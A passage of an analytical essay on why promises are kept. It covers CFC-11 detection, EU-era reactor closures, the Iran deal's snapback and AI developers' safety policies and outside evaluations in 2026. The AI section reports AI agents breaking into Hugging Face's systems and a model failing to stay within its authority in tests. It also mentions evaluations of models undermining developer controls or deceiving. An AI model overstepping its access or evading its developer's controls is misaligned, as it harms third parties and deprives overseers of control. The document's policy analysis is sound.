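CFC-11 survives in the air for about fifty years, so roughly 2% of it breaks down annually. If scientists know the total amount and how fast it is changing, they can work out emissions:

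emissions = yearly change in the total + yearly breakdown.

In round numbers, if the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes, about 110,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, that implies emissions of 60,000 tonnes, and if it falls by only 37,000, emissions must be 73,000. Some emissions are legal and expected because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but these leaks should shrink over time.

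Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, tracked the gas using measurements from remote stations around the world. Its concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then declined about half as fast. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

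The weak point in this method is the breakdown rate. If air circulated differently between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, where CFC-11 breaks down, the decline could slow without any new emissions. More detailed simulations indicated that such changes might make the true increase in emissions as much as 50% smaller, but could not account for all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which points to a new source in the north.

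In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced much of the global increase to that region. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan measure the air often enough to record short spikes in pollution. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air had come from, then calculated which pattern of emissions best reproduced the spikes. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase and came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The most likely explanation was new production.

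The extra emissions over those four years came to about 28,000 tonnes, nearly as much as Russia made in its last year of production. Production must have been larger than that, because foam traps most of the gas when the foam is made and releases it slowly.

Field investigators found the users faster than atmospheric scientists did. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam companies in several Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government began inspecting foam makers across the country. Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019, according to a second study that Montzka led in 2021. The timing suggests that enforcement worked, although it depended on the Chinese government to carry it out.

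More than five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication. Throughout the later part of that period, China had an agreement with the Fund worth up to $380 million, so the promisee had plenty to withhold. In the small model, L was large but p was close to zero, the reverse of the case of the coal plants in the Western Balkans.

The discovery also depended on where the stations happened to be. Rigby and colleagues could not assign the rest of the increase to any region, because few stations measure often enough near other possible sources. In 2019 the parties asked their scientific and technical advisers to look into the gaps, and the EU later funded work on where new stations would be most useful. Stations downwind in neighbouring countries have the advantage of not needing permission from a government with something to hide.

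### Was compliance cheap?

An obvious objection to drawing broad lessons from the Protocol is that CFCs had substitutes. A refrigerator maker that gives up CFCs can still sell refrigerators, while Lithuania had no new power station to replace Ignalina. Downs and colleagues would add that high compliance with an easy promise is weak evidence that hard ones will be kept.

The objection is largely right for Russia's producers. Their output had fallen by almost 90% since 1990, mainly because Russian industry had shrunk, and in 1998 they were using about a tenth of their capacity. If they sold CFCs for $2 a kilogram at a 10% profit margin, their 1998 output would have earned them about $2.8 million, and the $17.3 million held back until closure was worth about six years' profit. The companies also used the compensation to develop new products, including substitutes for the chemicals they had stopped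 making, and few power station owners could expect such terms.

The users' costs varied much more. Plastik, which made car parts, needed about $2.2 million to convert its foam lines, and more than a quarter of that went on safety because one of its new gases was flammable. Closing the factories cost about 90 cents per kilogram of their final year's output, while helping one refrigerator repair business in Pyatigorsk recover and reuse its CFCs cost $60 per kilogram saved.

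Firms also did not switch to the substitutes on their own. The World Bank found that Russian users put off converting as long as cheap CFCs were available, and that producers would keep supplying CFCs unless someone paid them to stop. Substitutes made the deal affordable, but it still needed the payments and the ban.

China's foam makers also had substitutes, but some went back to CFC-11 to save a little on each batch. If the saving in the small model is 5, instead of the 30 in the original example, and the penalty is 50, a firm complies only if its chance of being caught is above 10%. Before 2018, an illegal producer in Shandong could reasonably have thought its chance was lower than that.

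## What separates the kept promises from the broken ones

Bulgaria promised three times to close reactors at the Kozloduy plant. It broke the first promise and kept the other two. The table compares those three promises with seven others.

| Promise | Compliance cost | Reward already received | Reward still to come | Who verified | Legal form | Irreversible step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
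| Close Kozloduy 1–4 (1993) | Four reactors at a plant supplying 45.5% of electricity | ECU 24 million grant | None | EBRD | Grant agreement | None | Broken |
| Close Kozloduy 1 and 2 (1999) | Two of those reactors | Invitation to accession talks | Membership and aid | Commission | Political understanding | None before closure | Kept |
| Close Kozloduy 3 and 4 (2005) | The other two | Signed accession treaty | Membership the next day, and aid | Commission | Accession treaty | None before closure | Kept |
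| Close Chernobyl (1995) | 5% of electricity | Some grants | Money for dismantling, and loans | G7 and Commission | Non-binding memorandum | None before closure | Kept |
| Close Ignalina (2003) | About 70% of electricity | Membership | Aid | Commission | Accession treaty | None before closure | Kept |
| Close Bohunice V1 (2003) | About 9% of electricity for the first reactor | Membership | Aid | Commission | Accession treaty | None before closure | Kept, after preparations for a restart |
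| Upgrade Temelín (2001) | Extra engineering and analysis | End of Austria's block on the energy chapter, then membership | None | Experts from both countries and the Council | Disputed | Some new equipment | Disputed |
| Limit coal plants' hours and emissions (from 2018) | Lost output, or the price of filters | Access to the EU energy market | Membership, with no direct link to coal | Energy Community Secretariat | Binding treaty | None | Broken |
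| Close Russia's CFC and halon factories (1998) | A few million dollars of profit a year | 30% of compensation | 70%, once all seven had closed | Consultants and an expert panel | Treaty decision and grant agreement | Permanent closure of production lines | Kept, six months late |
| End China's CFC production (1999) | Low, because substitutes existed | Earlier yearly payments | The next yearly payment | World Bank | Treaty and funding agreement | Factory closures | Kept early, but illegal production followed |

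### Law, inspection, cost and reward

Whether a promise was legally binding is a poor predictor of whether it was kept. The Energy Community's limits on coal plants are binding, yet Bosnia, Montenegro and Serbia have all exceeded them. Ukraine closed Chernobyl under a memorandum that no court could enforce. Countries met every closure date set in an accession treaty, but they also had money or membership at stake, and Bulgaria closed Kozloduy 1 and 2 just as punctually under a political understanding. The treaties' clearest effect was to rule out extensions like the one the EBRD gave Bulgaria.

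Most breaches at the reactors and coal plants would have been obvious, yet only some governments kept their promises, so easy detection is not enough to secure compliance. Poor detection still does damage, as the dispute over Temelín's upgrades and illegal CFC-11 production in China show.

The size of the sacrifice explains the outcomes a little better. Ukraine gave up 5% of its electricity and Russia's factories gave up modest profits, and both countries kept their promises. But Lithuania made the largest sacrifice in the table and still closed both reactors on time.

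The explanation that best fits these cases is that promises were kept when a reward was still to come. Bulgaria ignored the 1993 agreement when it had nothing left to collect, and kept its later promises while it was waiting for membership. Russia's companies were waiting for most of their compensation. Even Chernobyl, which closed without any offer of membership, fits fairly well, because much of the grant money was for dismantling the plant. Van Oudenaren concluded in 2001 that the prospect of membership was working better than money, at least for the moment.

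Two groups of countries fit this explanation poorly. Lithuania and Slovakia complied even though most of their closures fell due after they had gained membership, the main reward. The Western Balkan states are still waiting for membership but break the coal limits.

One could defend the explanation by counting only rewards that the promisee would actually withhold over the breach in question. The EU kept negotiating with Montenegro while the Pljevlja plant ran far past its limit, but it would not open talks with Bulgaria without closure dates for Kozloduy. This refinement is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, because people usually judge what a promisee would have done after they know the outcome.

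Irreversible steps can't explain much of the difference between kept and broken promises, because only the factory closures involved such a step before the final payment. They matter more for whether a closure lasts. Slovakia could have restarted Bohunice within days in January 2009, but not after workers had removed the turbines.

These comparisons rest on very little evidence. Even if each of the table's six middle columns had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and ten promises can cover at most ten. Five of the ten promises came out of EU accession, with the same promisee and within a few years of each other. Firmer law, more money and the prospect of membership arrived together, so nobody can say with confidence which of them closed the reactors.

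The selection of cases is also a problem, because people write about cases like these for how they ended, and a government that quietly keeps a costly promise attracts little attention. The EBRD loan that Slovakia turned down isn't in the table, because Slovakia never made the promise. Kozloduy is the best comparison because the country and the reactor type stayed the same, but even there the reactors aged and the government changed.

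### How new EU members behave after entry

Political scientists have studied compliance with EU law across thousands of smaller obligations. *After conditionality* (Sedelmeier, 2008) examined infringements in the first four years after the 2004 enlargement. Although the new members no longer had to earn their membership, virtually all of them complied better than virtually all of the old members.

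In *Larger and more law abiding?*, Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017) extended the comparison to every enlargement since 1973. They counted reasoned opinions, the second formal stage of an infringement procedure, using a database of more than 12,000 cases. Raw totals would have been misleading because the amount of EU law had grown more than tenfold since 1978, so they compared each group of new members with the median old member over about ten years.

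New members complied better than old ones in three of the four enlargements. The exception was the 1980s enlargement, when Greece, Spain and Portugal joined. At their worst, these countries had more than twice as many infringements as the older members. They had weak administrations and faced high adjustment costs, but so did the eastern countries that joined from 2004. Börzel and Sedelmeier think the eastern countries did better because only they had to meet strict conditions for years before joining.

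Their statistical support for this is mixed. They ran three regression models that also controlled for a country's power, public support for the EU, and either wealth or administrative quality. Pre-accession conditionality had no significant effect in the first model. In the second it was significant when they controlled for wealth but not when they controlled for administrative quality, and in the third it was significant either way. They call the results preliminary. The variable marks which countries faced conditionality, so its estimated effect would also reflect anything else those countries had in common.

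The data may also make countries where few people complain look better than they are, because the Commission often learns of breaches from complaints by citizens and companies. Börzel and Sedelmeier checked this against studies of how governments apply EU rules in practice, and found some serious problems in the eastern countries, especially in social policy, but no general pattern of laws being passed but not applied.

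Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia had the best compliance records in the EU, which makes it less surprising that Lithuania and Slovakia closed reactors after joining. But most infringements concern rules that cost a government far less than losing a power station, so a good average is weak evidence that a country will keep a promise as demanding as closing Ignalina.

In *Compliance after Conditionality*, Sedelmeier (2016) suggests two reasons for the new members' good compliance record. Candidates had to adopt a huge amount of law quickly, so they set up specialised offices to manage the work, and many of these offices remained after entry. Through years of progress reports, governments also learned to see compliance as the mark of a deserving member. He compared combinations of conditions in ten new members and fifteen old ones and found support for both explanations.

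The incentive to comply can also weaken before a country joins. In *The temporal dimension of the credibility of EU conditionality*, Böhmelt and Freyburg (2013) studied candidates from 1998 to 2009. They rated each country's probability of joining from 0, if it lacked candidate status, to 1, once it had signed the accession treaty. Across 101 yearly observations, described in the study's web appendix, compliance rose with the probability of joining and then fell. The incentive to comply dropped substantially at or shortly before accession.

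Their measure of compliance comes from the Commission's reports, and the Commission may become less critical as entry approaches. That bias would make late compliance look better than it was, so it could have exaggerated the rise but could not have produced the fall. The finding supports the EU's decision to demand closure dates early, when it could still hold up the talks.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's external incentives model treats accession as a bargain over rewards and burdens. They have also reviewed how well the model works outside its original setting, and this table gives their overall ratings in words.

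| Setting | Size of incentives | Credibility | Domestic costs | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and Eastern Europe before entry | Very large | High | Moderate | Good |
| The same countries after entry, market law | Small | High | Low | Good |
| The same countries after entry, democracy | Large | Low | High | Poor |
| Western Balkans and Turkey before entry | Very large | Low | High | Poor |

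In every row, compliance tracks how credible the incentives were, while their size predicts very little. For example, the EU can suspend a member's rights for undermining democracy, which is a severe penalty. But all the other governments must first agree that a serious breach has occurred, so Hungary and Poland had little to fear. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier single out credibility as a crucial condition in the abstract of their review.

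Costs and credibility are closely correlated across the four rows, however, so the table can't separate their effects. Better evidence for credibility comes from cases in which a government complied despite the risk of serious political damage. Croatia, for example, cooperated with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia when the EU made the start of accession talks depend on General Ante Gotovina's arrest.

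### Incapable or unwilling?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes blame most breaches on unclear terms, lack of capacity or changing circumstances, while Downs and colleagues think compliance is high mainly because most promises require little of governments. If the Chayeses are right, broken promises should mostly be vague or beyond the means of the governments that made them, and advice and money should help governments comply. If Downs and colleagues are right, the broken promises should be demanding ones with weak penalties.

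Unclear terms explain only the dispute over Temelín. The promises governments plainly broke were among the clearest in the table, with calendar dates for Kozloduy and a 20,000-hour limit for some of the coal plants.

Lack of capacity explains more. Russia warned the other parties in advance that it would miss its ozone deadlines, and it closed its factories after donors had put together the money. That seems to fit the Chayeses' account. But the donors held back 70% of the compensation until inspectors had checked all seven companies, as they would if they were worried about cheating.

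Illegal CFC-11 production in China also supports both sides. The national government had closed licensed production early and may have lacked the means to watch every small factory. The factories were cheating to save money, and global emissions fell after inspectors started looking for them.

The coal plants are harder to explain with the Chayeses' argument. The Western Balkan governments lack money and new power stations, but they had years of notice, and in Bosnia a parliament openly declared that it intended to run two plants past their limits. Announcing a breach in advance shows that it was a choice, even if all the options were bad.

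Downs and colleagues explain Kozloduy in 1993 and the coal plants well, since both were costly promises with almost no penalty. They can also explain Chernobyl as a fairly shallow promise that needed little enforcement. Ignalina is harder for them to explain, because Lithuania gave up most of its electricity production. Their account works if Lithuania closed the plant because its remaining aid was under threat, but not if it did so because its leaders wanted to be good members.

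The broader evidence makes it hard to separate will from capacity. Hille and Knill studied 13 candidates and found that a working bureaucracy was a crucial precondition for compliance, according to Böhmelt and Freyburg's *Forecasting Candidate States' Compliance with EU Accession Rules, 2017-50*. This supports the Chayeses' emphasis on capacity. But countries set up the specialised offices that Sedelmeier describes because the EU would not have admitted them if they had failed to adopt its laws, and the offices remained after that incentive was gone.

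Bulgaria shows how much keeping a promise depends on what was promised. In 2008 it became the first member to have no EU directives overdue for adoption into national law, as Gateva notes, while the Commission was criticising it for slow progress on corruption and the courts. A general shortage of capacity can't explain both results. The demands on the courts were vaguer, carried weaker sanctions, and probably threatened people in power more.

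### When the promisee leaves

In the cases above, the promisee stayed in the deal, but the United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU.

One of the limits concerned an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons. In January 2016 Iran removed the vessel at the reactor's core and filled it with concrete. The main sanctions relief followed within days, once IAEA inspectors had confirmed this and Iran's other steps. The side receiving a promise is safest when the other side first takes an irreversible step and gets the reward only after that step is verified.

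In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and began restoring its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the agreed limits. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then began exceeding them in July 2019. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and far above the deal's cap of 3.67%. The Arak reactor was still not running when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

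Iran broke the limits it could easily reverse within about three years of the American withdrawal, while the physical change at Arak lasted. That change may have been less permanent than it looked. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, said on television in 2019 that Iran had secretly bought a spare set of tubes for the reactor.

A promisor that expects the promisee to leave will be reluctant to take such a step. In the small model the reward is worth 100 and compliance costs 30. Suppose that the promisee either delivers the whole reward, with probability *q*, or leaves before delivering anything. If the promisor can then undo its concession at no cost, its expected gain is

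*q* × (100 − 30).

With *q* = 0.25 this comes to 17.5, so the deal is still worth accepting. If it can't undo the concession, its expected gain is

*q* × 100 − 30,

which is −5, so it should refuse. The more final the step, the more the promisor needs to trust the other side.

A milder version of this happened in EU enlargement. Macedonia (now North Macedonia) adopted EU rules eagerly after applying in 2004, and the Commission repeatedly recommended opening accession talks, but Greece blocked them because of a dispute over the country's name. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that Macedonia's adoption of EU rules slowed from 2010.

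The Iran agreement protected the countries that received Iran's promises much better than it protected Iran. UN sanctions normally require a Security Council resolution, which needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Under that rule, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions on Iran once the Council had lifted them.

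Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, avoided this by making the return of sanctions the default. Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of a serious failure to perform, and the old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto the return, because it did not require a vote, while Britain, France or the United States could veto a resolution to prevent it. The Commission's proposal for Montenegro's accession treaty is similar, in that a sanction would take effect unless enough governments voted to stop it.

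Iran had no comparable protection. If the other side withdrew the relief, Iran could stop observing its own limits but could not restore the relief.

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran gave inspectors access again, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to talks with the United States. On 19 September only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the proposal failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

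Iran, Russia and China called the move legally void, arguing that the Europeans had not kept their side of the agreement. The clause could formally restore the sanctions without their consent, but it could not make Russia and China apply them. In November 2025 Iran ended an inspection arrangement it had reached with the IAEA two months earlier.

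## What AI developers have promised about deployment, and what became of it

When AI developers promise to hold back a dangerous model, usually no one has offered them a reward for doing so. By contrast, the EU could refuse to open accession talks with Bulgaria, and the World Bank could withhold 70% of the money for Russia's CFC factories. A developer that publishes its own safety policy writes the conditions, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy.

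A developer still has something to lose by breaking its word. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. Those companies then became much more interested in the practice, he writes, and customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's influence, but if he is right, a company that drops a popular safety practice loses recruits and customers to its rivals. In the small model, L stands for this loss after a breach.

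Most of these promises are if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards ready or halt. Testing and safeguards cost money, but a company that halts can lose its place in the market, so the promise to halt is the hardest to keep.

### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds:

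- a model that gives people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe;
- a model that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
- a model that people rely on so heavily, and that has so much access and independence, that it could plausibly commit sabotage with disastrous results;
- a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, for now in AI research itself.

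Anthropic then separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the first threshold, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include controls against theft of the model's weights and software that screens conversations for dangerous content. Its industry recommendations are more demanding. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" at each threshold that their models won't cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

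Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information.

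The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and during development too if the model is Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes a decision that the board can reverse.

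OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

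Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company runs tests designed to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model does reach one, a company governance body must approve a written case for the model's safety before general release. Google DeepMind expects to revise the framework as knowledge improves, and warns that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

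All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. They also allow themselves to do less if a competitor does less.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outgrew its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

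The pledge to pause was getting closer to taking effect. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced in its running history of the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company announced a complete rewrite of the policy that left out the pledge.

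Anthropic said it changed the promise because a pause by one company might make the world less safe. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it changed the promise before having to stop anything to keep it.

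Some press coverage made the change sound broader than it was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. It gave up its promise about future models, including a commitment to much stronger security against theft by states, which became a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic replaced the general pledge with a promise to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

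That leaves out the situation people worry about most, where several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases it hasn't listed, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic has also revised the threshold that triggers these promises. A model is "highly capable" if it passes the automated research threshold. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Effective computing power combines gains from more chips and better algorithms. If it normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace.

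In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that only an increase in the overall pace of progress would count toward the threshold. If progress from other sources halved and AI tools made up the difference, the threshold would not be crossed, even though AI would be doing half the work. Anthropic argues, reasonably, that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. But crossing the threshold can also make outside review compulsory, so a narrower definition may delay that review too, unless the Trust asks for one.

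Earlier amendments followed a similar pattern. Each time Anthropic found a gap between its policy and its practice, it changed the policy at least partly to fit the practice. In 2024 it admitted it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It had not designed some of its tests to show the safety margin the policy required, so it dropped the numerical requirement. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its next level of security to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that level had to protect against. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and none of the lapses was serious.

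Outside reviewers have so far had influence but little power. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. This was a criticism of the argument, not a finding that the models were dangerous. Anthropic's policy does not oblige it to stop when a reviewer rejects its case.

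### Models that the companies held back in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it stopped internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, identified the model as OpenAI's first at that level. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited access to the model's full abilities to a small group of testers.

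Because of the threshold, OpenAI slowed its work and sold a less useful product than it had built. Under the 2025 framework, it was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided, in less than a month, that it could go ahead, so it kept its promise according to its own interpretation of what the promise required.

At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. Giving up a planned launch was probably more expensive than restricting one. The thresholds in the 2025 framework concern a model's capabilities, but the problem with GPT-6.1 was its behavior, so the decision seems to have gone beyond what the written thresholds required.

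OpenAI was also under pressure at the time. In July its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models.

Anthropic held back its next model without saying that any threshold required it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training, which the company could extend in January if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from its model-building teams.

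*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A pause in release is easier to verify than a pause in training, because releases are public and outsiders cannot easily see whether Anthropic is training a model.

Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try this for 14 days. In October, it promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

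Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay. Investors may have thought a six-week delay would cost the company little, or even help its reputation, but one morning's trading in a stock listed less than a month earlier is weak evidence. If delays do cost this little, the companies' main argument against promising them is weaker.

Except for the limits on Astra, the companies' main acts of restraint in 2026 appear to have been voluntary. A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes without breaking a promise, so outsiders have less reason to rely on it.

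### When matching promises hold

A company that fears falling behind a rival can make a promise to hold back its model only as long as the rival does the same. Suppose two companies each have a powerful model ready. Releasing early is worth 30 to each company, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, that is worth 40 to the company in customers kept and accidents avoided.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
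|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 40 | 0 |
| Company releases | 70 | 30 |

Each company does better by releasing, whatever its rival does, so without an agreement both release and get 30, although they would get 40 if both held back. This is why a promise to pause alone is hard to keep, and Anthropic's argument for dropping its own such promise has the same structure.

Now suppose that each company promises to hold back while the other does, and to release as soon as it catches the other cheating. In the model from the first section, a promisor complies if p × L > C. Here C is the 30 it gains by releasing, and L is the 40 it loses when its rival stops holding back. The promise holds if

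p × 40 > 30, or p > 0.75.

This threat is much more credible than the EU's threats to its applicants, because a company that catches its rival cheating is free to do what it already wanted to do.

How soon the rival detects a breach and responds matters as much as whether it detects one. If the rival takes half of the agreed period to discover the breach and release its own model, the cheater loses only 20 of the 40, so it gains from cheating even if discovery is certain.

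Companies outside the agreement can ruin it as well. Suppose a third developer takes so many of the customers that the other two now value each other's restraint at only 25. They would get 25 each by holding back and 30 each by releasing, so neither would want the agreement even if both could be trusted completely. This explains why Anthropic's second promise depends on *all* relevant competitors having strong safety measures. It also shows how rarely the promise may apply. If Anthropic had four such competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all four would do so is

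0.8^4 ≈ 0.41.

Clauses that relax a promise when others misbehave can also trigger one another. One developer's careless release might allow OpenAI to loosen its requirements, and Anthropic might then lack the evidence of strong safety among its competitors that would oblige it to delay.

Matching promises should therefore work best for public releases, which everyone can see, and worst for training and for models that a company uses only internally, where p may be close to zero. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step would raise p by having companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek agreement with China on safety.

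### The outside evaluators

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

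Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. Anthropic evidently gave up some of that control, at least with METR. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the scheme look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR, which Anthropic chose itself, can only tell people what it found.

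OpenAI set out its terms more gradually. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November it named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on announcements by two of them, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It also uses two press reports, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

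| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developer's controls | Selected models and training data; OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
| Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
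| METR | Two assessments connected with OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

This is more than outsiders had before, but it falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. When an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That rule might well deter employees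 from reporting something embarrassing.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Apollo Research also secured the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers can at least judge how much weight its findings deserve.

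Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he may have a grievance, but he also knew what investigators needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors. He thinks it may satisfy the White House accord OpenAI signed in September, but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

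In the model's terms, OpenAI had little to lose by doing less than it had promised, because Anthropic had committed itself unconditionally and had nothing to withdraw when OpenAI's version turned out weaker. A conditional offer would have put more pressure on OpenAI, but it might also have left both companies without evaluators while they argued over terms. Compliance was also hard to check because nobody had defined "employee-like access". Checking against a list of systems, staff and publication rights would have been far easier.

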